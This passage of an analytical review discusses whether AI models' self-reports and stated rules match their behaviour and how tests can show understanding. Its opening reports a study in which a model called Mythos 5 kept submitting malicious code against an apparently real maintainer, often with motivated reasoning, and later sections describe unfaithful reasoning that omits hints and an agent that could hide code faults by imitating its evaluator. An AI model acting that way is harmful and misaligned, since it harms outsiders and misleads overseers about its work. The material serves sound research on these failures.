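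*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers then replayed the incident without any connection to the internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Starting from the same summary, they either let the model continue or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

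With about four additions on average, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

Many of the attacks may be closer to thoughtlessness than to acting against a judgement already made. In the runs where models attacked, they explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11–57% of cases, depending on the model. A direct question draws the model's attention to what it has to consider, but nothing in the task did. Missing understanding is not a very good explanation of the attacks, because the model could draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked. Faulty execution is also a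 poor explanation, since refraining from an attack requires no skill.

When Mythos 5 did consider the question during the task, it often reached the convenient answer. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this was motivated reasoning. They also suggest that training to avoid harm may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the training details needed to check this.

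Two caveats apply. First, the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models instead of six. Second, the replays were simulated, so a model was correct to suspect this while acting. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. Opus 5.5, the one model without the gap, may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its conduct.

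In a further variation, the researchers kept the 16 additions and added a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 samples, whereas before it had attacked in every sample. It could follow the rule and could say that the rule applied, but it seldom obeyed the rule unless it was stated explicitly, even when the model had facts from which it could have worked the rule out.

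## Models that apply a rule but cannot state it, or state another one

Claude Mythos 5 could state that an attack would harm outsiders, but it kept attacking. Models also show the opposite gap when they answer correctly but state the wrong rule or can't state one at all.

### Right grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to solve the 480 tasks in ConceptARC and write down the rule behind each grid. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand, calling a rule intended if it expressed the idea the task's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted every demonstration but relied on something else, and incorrect if it did not fit the demonstrations. When four people independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on about 85% of them on average.

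One of the unintended rules came from OpenAI's o3, on a puzzle about above and below. The solver should notice a second colour that stands out by its position, but o3 looked for the colour with the largest code number and used it to overwrite the other colour in the cells above. In both demonstrations, the colour that stood out happened to have the larger number. The columns below are an invented, simplified version in which a differently coloured cell at the bottom spreads its colour upwards, and zeros are background.

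| Column, top to bottom | Odd cell spreads upwards | o3's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 3 3 3 8 | 0 8 8 8 8 | 0 8 8 8 8 |
| 0 3 3 3 2 | 0 2 2 2 2 | 0 3 3 3 2 |

In the second column, o3's rule picks 3 as the largest colour, finds no 2 above any of the 3s, and changes nothing.

The next table shows how often each kind of rule accompanied a correct grid. The models received the grids as digits and could run Python code.

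| Solver | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Most of the gap comes from unintended rules, which work on the demonstrations but aren't the ones the puzzles were designed to test. People gave incorrect rules almost as often as o3 did.

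The human figure of 7% is uncertain because the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of the rules behind people's right answers. Leaving those rules out raises the figure to 9%. Counting them all as unintended or incorrect would raise it to 26%, about the same as o3's, but it seems unlikely that they all were. The human data, which came from an earlier study, also include no rules for wrong answers.

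The human participants saw coloured images, and nobody has checked whether people given digits would start ranking colours by number. But digits can't be the whole explanation, because o3 also gave unintended rules for 19% of the grids it solved from images. Some unintended rules also don't involve colour codes. For a puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This works on the demonstrations, presumably because a covered shape has gaps, and it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. In this case, asking for the rule revealed a shortcut that testing the model on those other grids would not have revealed.

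A model that states an unintended rule may still be accurately reporting the rule it used. With digits as input, o3's grids matched its stated rules 98% of the time, so it may have used the odd rules it described. The sorting mainly measures whether the model's rule matches the one the designers intended. The researchers also ran each model three times on 48 grids, and its rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

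With images, the models were better at stating rules than at applying them. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks and solved 29.2%. Gemini stated it on 23.5% and solved 5.8%, and Claude stated it on 14.4% and solved 6.9%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, and about half of o3's answers contained a visual mistake. With digits, o3 stated the intended rule on only about 57% of tasks while solving 75.6%. A score based on grids alone therefore underrates o3's grasp of the intended ideas with images and overrates it with digits. Beger and colleagues did not test the much stronger models that have since replaced all three.

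### Classifying text without being able to state the rule

The ConceptARC models nearly always wrote down some rule, and usually a workable one. An older experiment found a model that could learn a rule but not state it at all. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models strings of five words, labelled "True" or "False" according to a hidden rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The model had to label a new string or state the rule. To check that a model had learned this rule and not a similar one, the researchers also altered the strings, for instance by misspelling the key word or replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato".

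They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on examples of the task) until it labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten kinds of rule. They then asked it to state the rule in 200 cases, and it got none right. When it had to choose between two statements instead, it did better than chance on only about half of the rules. GPT-4 did much better without fine-tuning. From examples in the prompt, it correctly stated about 72% of the rules from the three kinds it classified best, compared with 7% for GPT-3 on its own best three.

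GPT-3 seems to resemble the people in Arthur Reber's experiments, who could sort strings of letters but could say little about the grammar behind them. When Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on correct explanations, it still stated no rules correctly for seven of the ten kinds, and stated more than 15% correctly for only one. The training should have helped much more if the problem were that GPT-3 was never much good at answering questions, and that rewarding it only for "True" and "False" had made this worse.

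### Describing what training taught

Somewhat newer models can sometimes do what GPT-3 could not. In an experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between known cities and unknown ones with names like "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown one. A single distance only places the unknown city somewhere on a large circle, but many together can identify it as, for example, Paris. When the researchers asked which city it was, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time, averaged over five unknown cities. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model wrote no reasoning before answering. It could also often pick out a common food of the city.

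The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of simple functions with random names. One example might show a function turning 19 into 6. When asked what the function computes, the model could answer that it divides by 3 and rounds down. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although its training examples only went from input to output.

GPT-3.5 struggled to define more complicated functions. It also did poorly, though better than guessing, when the training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. A name may give the model something to attach the rule to, and it lets the questioner refer to the rule. The rules in Sherburn's experiment had no names, which may partly explain why GPT-3 could not state them.

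In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues asked whether models can describe their own habits as well as facts about the world. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that did not describe the habit. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a model described its predisposition in choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, which had learned to write code with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

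Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, looked for more detailed self-knowledge. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the value of an attribute and each w is its weight, anywhere from −100 to 100. A negative weight on ceiling height means this Macbeth prefers low ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices per character and never showed it the weights. They then used new choices it made to estimate the weights it had learned, and afterward asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

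The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The weights were random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense about flats, and GPT-4o's reports before fine-tuning correlated only 0.10 with the weights it later learned. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for characters whose weights were not in those examples. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. The model was also playing a part, so it may have learned facts about Macbeth the way GPT-3.5 learned facts about City 50337.

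Plunkett and colleagues also give a simpler explanation of the risk-seeking result. The training that made the model take risks may also have made it call itself risk-seeking, without the description depending on the habit. Other researchers have produced both the habit and the description by adding one fixed vector to a model's activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats this as a sign that the model introspects, but the result fits the simpler explanation at least as well, since a vector that pushes the model towards the idea of risk could change both its choices and its descriptions.

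A model's description of itself can change when its behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model toxic more generally. The fine-tuned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original did, and the ratings shifted back after further training reversed the effect.

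### What models know about their ordinary behaviour

Fine-tuning gives a model a pronounced new habit, which should be easy to notice. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) instead tested whether nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could predict behaviour they already had. One of its nine sets of tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each exam subject. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted a rate of 0% in every subject.

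Each score below is the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across the situations in a set.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
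| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Models did better when they saw the questions, but not when they were asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model answers questions about itself from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. The most capable models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. When a high rate was bad, models also gave themselves rates about 15 points lower than they gave a generic agent.

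These results are compatible with the work on risk-seeking models. A model could know that it gives in to users too often without knowing in which subjects it does so most, and the correlation measures only whether it knows which subjects those are. On some tests, self-knowledge could also add little because the models all behaved much alike.

Training seems to improve models' descriptions of themselves, though how far the improvement extends is less clear. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data can predict it. As Plunkett and colleagues note, a model might do this by working out its answer and then describing it, which would not explain why it gives that answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that a model can also learn to describe its own internal features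 more accurately than other models can.

Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the model partly described how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, got a more encouraging result when they trained models to explain which features of an input had influenced their answers. Even when the training explanations came from an earlier version of a model, the trained model's explanations often fitted its current behaviour better than they fitted the earlier version's. This happened only as long as the old explanations remained close enough to the current behaviour.

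### Explaining how one got the answer

Sherburn and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes a model's behaviour on a wide enough range of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This lets researchers test faithfulness without looking inside the model, but Sherburn and colleagues accept that a match does not prove the model uses the stated rule. A model whose real rule is "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" would appear to use the rule "contains 'lizard'" until someone tested it with the invented word.

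The definition has a further weakness if two methods always give the same answers, because no set of answers could then show which one a model used. Addition is such a case. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers used circuit tracing to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to give the answer straight away. They found separate paths working in parallel:

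1. One path estimates the size of the sum and arrives at something near 92.
2. Another path handles only the last digits. It has in effect memorised that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had carried anything. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums. If so, nothing in training forced the explanation to match the calculation.

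This is a single case, and circuit tracing captures only a fraction of what a model computes. Claude also gave its explanation after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used those steps to reach the answer, and the same explanation might then have been an accurate account of what it did.

Reasoning that comes before the answer can be unfaithful too. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal states that matched its written steps. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. When they suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to make up the steps.

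### Whether written reasoning mentions the cue

Researchers can test reasoning on a larger scale by asking a multiple-choice question once without help and again with a hint, such as the claim that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of such cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Young reports that an earlier study at Anthropic found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's study, the rate was more closely related to how developers had trained a model than to its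 size.

These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and suppressing it. But final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, and a model can repeat a hint without acknowledging that the hint affected its answer.

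A model can also mention the hint in its reasoning without the mention affecting its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step matters to the final answer, and sometimes no step is critical, including those that mention the hint. Other researchers test the same thing by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changes. When they did this with Claude models, the effect varied widely between tasks, according to Young.

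If a model is told that the answer to a chemistry question is B and then gives a sound argument for B that doesn't mention the hint, the hint weakens the case that the model understands the chemistry, because it might not have found the answer without help. Asking a related question with no hint tests the model's chemistry without relying on its account of how it reached the answer.

### How people compare

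People also misreport why they did things, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when they denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings. For judging whether models are worse, the closest comparison is with an experiment on learning logical rules. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues showed people small sets of coloured shapes and asked which ones were "wudsy", a made-up word. They gave the correct answers after each set, so people could gradually work out the rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the same shapes and asked it to state the rule before labelling each new set.

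For the 34 rules that need only words like "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 labelled 93.4% of the later objects correctly, and people labelled 93.2%. GPT-4's labels agreed with its own stated rule 96.3% of the time. But its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the rules.

One true rule was "circle implies blue", under which everything is wudsy except circles that aren't blue. GPT-4 stated the rule as "rectangle or triangle", which misclassifies only blue circles and fitted 93% of the labels it had seen. On harder rules, such as "same colour as another object", GPT-4 never stated a rule equivalent to the true one by the end. It tended to combine descriptions of objects that had been wudsy so far.

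Loo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's stated rules and its labels probably come from a common internal representation. The rules and labels may also agree because GPT-4 wrote the rule first and could then follow it. When it did not have to state a rule, its accuracy on the easier rules was 98.7%, which is some evidence that it worked differently in that condition. Beger and colleagues' models also gave the rule before the grid, so the order may partly explain the close match there too. In PotARCin, models wrote their programs and gave their answers in separate conversations, and most of their wrong answers contradicted the programs.

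Nobody knows how often people would have stated the true rule, so 44.1% could be better or worse than the human rate. Piantadosi and colleagues asked people to describe their rules but did not analyse the descriptions, reporting only that they were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may get the labels right with long, patched-together rules that differ from the ones the experimenters intended.

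### What a wrong self-report shows

When Claude explains how it added 36 and 59, it describes carrying the 1. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it isn't how Claude got the answer. In terms of Chen and colleagues' question "Does S understand T?", the explanation is evidence for understanding if T is addition, but evidence against it if T is Claude's own way of adding. A model that misreports its own method lacks self-knowledge, but it may still understand the subject.

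Hills could accept this, since she asks for explanations of the subject, not of one's own method. But someone who judges understanding by internal mechanism can't use Claude's description of how it adds to decide whether its method counts as understanding. They have to examine the method itself.

A model that speeds up a program but is wrong about what made it faster lacks some understanding of the program, even if it can accurately describe its own workings. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer, and explain why their changes worked. The models often improved the result while naming the wrong cause, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. When models instead chose settings for training a neural network,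 where the causes were easier to observe, the rate of correct explanation was 30 points higher than the success rate. The size of this reversal is uncertain because the study covered only two tasks and had wide margins of error.

Chacón Sartori also thinks a successful action should be based on the correct explanation. Claude's answer of 95 apparently was not based on its explanation. This requirement is reasonable if people want to use the explanation to predict what Claude will do next. It seems too strict as a requirement for understanding addition, because an adult who simply remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 would also fail it, even if she could prove the sum by counting beans.

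## When success under changed conditions is valid evidence of understanding

A model can misdescribe how it reached a right answer, so testers usually have to judge its understanding from the answers themselves. Their reasoning tends to go like this:

1. The system gave right answers after the conditions changed.
2. A system that relied on a shortcut would probably have given wrong ones.
3. So the system probably uses the rule.
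4. A system that uses the rule across a wide range of conditions understands what the rule describes.

Any of these steps can go wrong, and a famous puzzle seems to show that no amount of testing can establish which rule a system uses.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out the puzzle in 1982, building on Wittgenstein's pupil who adds 2. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

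x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the woman has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. A tester could rule out this version by asking for 68 + 57, but the sceptic can then raise the threshold to numbers too large for anyone to add in a lifetime. No possible record of her answers would distinguish plus from that version of quus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets the woman know every fact about her own mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that she means plus, so the problem is not a shortage of evidence. An instruction in her mind can't be that fact, because its words could have a quus-like meaning too. Kripke's sceptic also denies that a machine could settle the matter by embodying addition. Anyone who finds these arguments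 convincing should therefore doubt the mechanism criterion as much as the success criterion.

People who test AI systems only need to know whether one rule is more probable than another. They can appeal to simplicity, since quus needs an extra clause and an arbitrary number that addition doesn't. The philosopher David Lewis similarly said that addition is a more natural thing to mean. Critics reply that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about themselves is simplest. That is a good objection to a theory of what people mean, but it doesn't affect testers, who have to infer what someone else's system is doing.

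Simplicity is a reason to reject quus, but some shortcuts are simple too. To rule those out, the tester needs cases where the rule and the shortcut predict different results.

### What ten right answers are worth

Suppose that after a change in conditions, a system that uses the rule gets 95% of questions right, since it occasionally slips, and a system that uses a particular shortcut gets 60% right. A model answers ten such questions correctly. If the results are independent,

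P(ten right | rule) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599

P(ten right | shortcut) = 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

Ten right answers are about 99 times as probable from a system that uses the rule as from one that uses the shortcut. The tester multiplies her earlier odds by this likelihood ratio. If she first thought the shortcut 20 times as likely as the rule, she should now favour the rule by 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1.

Now suppose the ten questions are so alike that a system gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. Ten right answers then have a probability of 0.95 under the rule and 0.6 under the shortcut. The ratio is about 1.6, the same as for a single question, so the tester should still think the shortcut about 13 times as likely. If instead the shortcut works on all ten questions or on none, while a system using the rule makes mistakes independently on each question, a perfect score has a probability of 0.599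 under the rule and 0.6 under the shortcut, and so favours neither. This is why the 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic, which came from only 100 templates, are much weaker evidence than 5,000 unrelated ones.

A thousand sums with numbers below 57 provide no evidence about whether a system is computing plus or Kripke's original quus, because both functions give the same answers and the likelihood ratio is 1. A single sum with a number of 57 or more is nearly decisive, because the two functions then give different answers.

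Wrong answers count for more than right ones in this example. A model using the rule answers wrongly 5% of the time and one using the shortcut 40%, so each wrong answer favours the shortcut by 8 to 1. Nine right answers and one wrong favour the rule by about 8 to 1, compared with 99 to 1 for ten right answers.

The calculation compares only two hypotheses. Even when correct answers are strong evidence against one shortcut, they are no evidence against another that would produce the same answers. A tester therefore has to think of the other possible shortcuts before she can choose questions that they would get wrong.

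### How big a change, and what kind

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that arbitrarily small departures from familiar conditions can destroy a system's claim to general competence. If so, testers cannot rely only on measuring how far a test departs from those conditions. The paper measures departures by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tasks.

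Let μ be the current mix of tasks, F the set of tasks that the system fails, and η any number between 0 and 1. Majumdar's lemma is that if F contains even one task t, there is another mix μ′, no further than η from μ, in which the system fails at least a share η of the time. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let μ′ present t with probability η and otherwise draw a task from μ, so that μ′(F) ≥ η.
2. For any set of tasks S, μ′(S) differs from μ(S) by η times the difference between μ(S) and either 0 or 1, which is at most η.

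The lemma is correct, but the damage is never larger than the shift. F is itself a set of tasks, so by the definition of the distance,

μ′(F) ≤ μ(F) + η

If a system fails 1% of tasks now, a shift of 0.01 can't make it fail more than 2%. If the standard tolerates failures on 5% of tasks, disqualifying the system would take a shift of at least 0.04. Majumdar's theorem requires a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate, so the conclusion that an arbitrarily small shift can disqualify a system is too strong, except when the system already fails at the tolerated rate or the standard allows no failures. Every human also fails at some task, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing.

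The distance is also a poor guide to how demanding a test is. If a tester changes the name in every question, none of the original questions remain, so the distance is 1, the maximum, even though the questions are solved the same way. Asking whether a question lies outside the range of the training data doesn't help much either. Freeborn describes work by Randall Balestriero and colleagues on the convex hull, the region that the training examples enclose. When inputs have more than about 100 dimensions, as they do in nearly all practical problems, a new input almost never falls inside that region, so by this measure nearly every prediction a network makes is an extrapolation.

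Success under changed conditions is better evidence of understanding if the change would make a rival rule fail. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's rule about the second-smallest colour code would fail if we gave the same ARC grids new colour codes.

### What the system had a chance to learn

A change in conditions can reveal which of two rules a system learned and still be an unfair test of understanding, if the training examples fit both rules. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. If the numbers are in binary, every even number ends in 0, so the examples fit "copy the number" and "copy everything except the last digit, then write 0" equally well. Most people would choose plain copying, but that preference doesn't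 come from the examples. The network's answers for odd numbers show that it generalises differently from people, but not that it overlooked anything in the examples.

The same difficulty arises with causes. Imagine that a clinic has these records for 100 patients:

| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 30 | 10 |
| Not infected | 20 | 40 |

Suppose every patient now takes a drug that removes fever and does nothing else. If infection causes fever, 40% of patients will still be infected. If fever causes infection, 20% will be, the same rate as in patients who never had a fever (10 out of 50). A system could not learn which causes which from records made before the drug, however many it had. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that a system can adapt to changes like this only if its training data, perhaps with some further assumptions,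 identify the causal direction. They call this a hidden problem of causal discovery.

A system that had seen only the clinic's records and predicted 20% would be wrong about medicine even though it had interpreted its evidence correctly. The same prediction would be harder to excuse in a language model, since its training text presumably includes the fact that infections cause fevers. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the system the information it needs. Base-9 addition is a fair test because the question states the base, and ICLWorld gives each model a description or a video of the rule before asking it to act.

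### What success across many shifts guarantees

Richens and Everitt, who were both at Google DeepMind, also proved a theorem that supports the step from success to understanding. They represent the environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff, which they call utility. Its regret is the difference between the best expected utility available and what its own policy would earn on average:

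regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

A shift in their theorem is a local intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting it to zero or adding 3. Random mixtures of these interventions also count as shifts. If the agent knows which shift has occurred and has no regret after any of them, then for almost all such tasks an outsider can use the agent's decisions alone to work out the causal network behind the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent has a little regret, the outsider gets an approximate network that may omit weak causal links. The errors in this network grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can find good policies for all these shifts.

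To see how decisions can reveal causes, suppose an agent at the clinic has to guess whether a patient is infected. All the patients take the drug, and a random share r of them also catch the infection in a hospital outbreak. The agent knows r but not who caught it. If p is the rate of infection among treated patients without the outbreak, the chance that a patient is infected is r + (1 − r)p. The best guess changes from "not infected" to "infected" when this reaches one half, which happens at

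r = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

If infection causes fever, p is 0.4 and the agent should switch when r reaches one sixth, or about 17%. If fever causes infection, p is 0.2 and it should switch at 37.5%. An outsider can therefore vary r, see when the agent switches, and learn which one it treats as the cause, without asking it about causes. Richens and Everitt's proof applies this method throughout the network.

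The theorem makes it very hard to argue that a system could adapt to everything while having learned only surface correlations. But it assumes that the agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions on every variable, which no real test could cover. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full network. The theorem also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This is true of a diagnosis but not of a game, where each move changes the board.

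Others have relaxed some of these assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) says that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions whose effects matter. A related theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals in one fixed environment.

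Yamin and colleagues study an agent that has to work out which shift has occurred. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If an agent nearly always gets out of both, its memory at the junction must differ between the buildings. They prove a general version of this. But an agent can remember which building it is in while knowing little about the layout. To recover how the environment responds to actions, they must also assume that the agent's memory is good enough to predict its success at many other goals.

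Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish what form the knowledge takes. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of learning a causal model, but they prove only that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model. An enormous table listing the best decision for every shift would contain that information too. People who judge understanding by internal mechanism would still want to know whether the system has something more like a formula than a table.

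The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent will tell anyone what it has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Richens and Everitt co-wrote, shows that it may not. In one example, developers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would think. Both get full marks in training, and they differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favor any of the equally capable agents, it may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. That agent could know about a hidden fault and still call the code correct. So an agent can meet the theorem's standard of success and still not give honest explanations.

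### Robust and compact

Freeborn's account of understanding deals directly with the enormous table, because it combines robustness with compression. The robustness test changes features that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the background of a photograph or the symbols in a puzzle, and checks that the system's prediction stays about the same. The compression test asks whether the system has found something shorter than a list of its data. In the notation of Queloz and Beckmann's trade-off, the model M and the errors it leaves must together take fewer bits than the data D:

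L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

LOOK-UP needs a new entry for every new falling time, while EQUATION's formula stays the same length.

Freeborn regards the two tests as different ways of measuring the same thing, but each one catches something the other can miss:

| System | Robust | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP, the table of falling times | No | No |
| Blockhead, with every sensible conversation stored | Yes | No |
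| Claude Sonnet 4's rule about colour codes | No | Yes |
| EQUATION, within the conditions its formula covers | Yes | Yes |

Shortcuts are compact. Freeborn gives the example of an image classifier that compresses its training data by relying on texture or background, a pattern that won't hold when conditions change.

Robustness in Freeborn's sense is also a much weaker requirement than Richens and Everitt's. A program that always answers 5 is perfectly stable when the background changes. Freeborn excludes it by separately requiring accurate predictions, but a tester still needs questions where the right answer changes. Many of Richens and Everitt's shifts alter the best decision, and they learn about the agent from exactly those shifts. Freeborn mentions causal understanding as a promising extension but does not develop it.

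The compression test is difficult to apply to a neural network, because the network's size doesn't show how it uses its capacity. Freeborn cites experiments from 2017 in which networks large enough to memorise random labels still generalised well when the labels were real. Sometimes, though, behaviour alone is enough to show compression. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up only 2 × 10¹¹ bytes. If it can reliably add randomly chosen pairs without a calculator, it can't be looking up the sums in a table. It must have some compact method, though not necessarily the one in textbooks.

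### Failures that have little to do with understanding

So far the tester has taken right and wrong answers at face value. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 for respecting Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance when comparing humans with machines. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), use the term auxiliary oversight for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability tested. They compare a model that struggles with an incidental demand of a test to a student who knows the material but is too nervous to show it. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank argue in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) that such demands can hide smaller models' abilities. The robot arm in ICLWorld and the images in Beger and colleagues' study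 added demands of this kind.

An awkward answer format makes failure much weaker evidence but leaves the value of success unchanged. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the format spoils half of the answers that any system would otherwise get right. A system using the rule now succeeds 47.5% of the time and one using the shortcut 30%. A right answer still favours the rule by about 1.6 to 1, but a wrong answer now favours the shortcut by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.7 to 0.525), down from 8 to 1.

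A case from Kripke's discussion shows why it can be hard to identify a mere slip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Smith, who always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. Either she means addition and makes a systematic mistake, or she is correctly following a rule that has no carrying. Her answers to sums fit both explanations. A tester could ask her to count out two piles of 19 beans and put them together. If Smith then withdraws the 28, she was probably trying to add. If she insists that the beans are irrelevant, the other explanation becomes more likely.

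Critics can also be stricter with machines than with people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the habit of dismissing people's grammatical mistakes as slips while expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, which means judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. Giving people the same test under the same conditions would correct for this, but several of the best-known studies of language models didn't include that comparison.

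### Successes that have little to do with understanding

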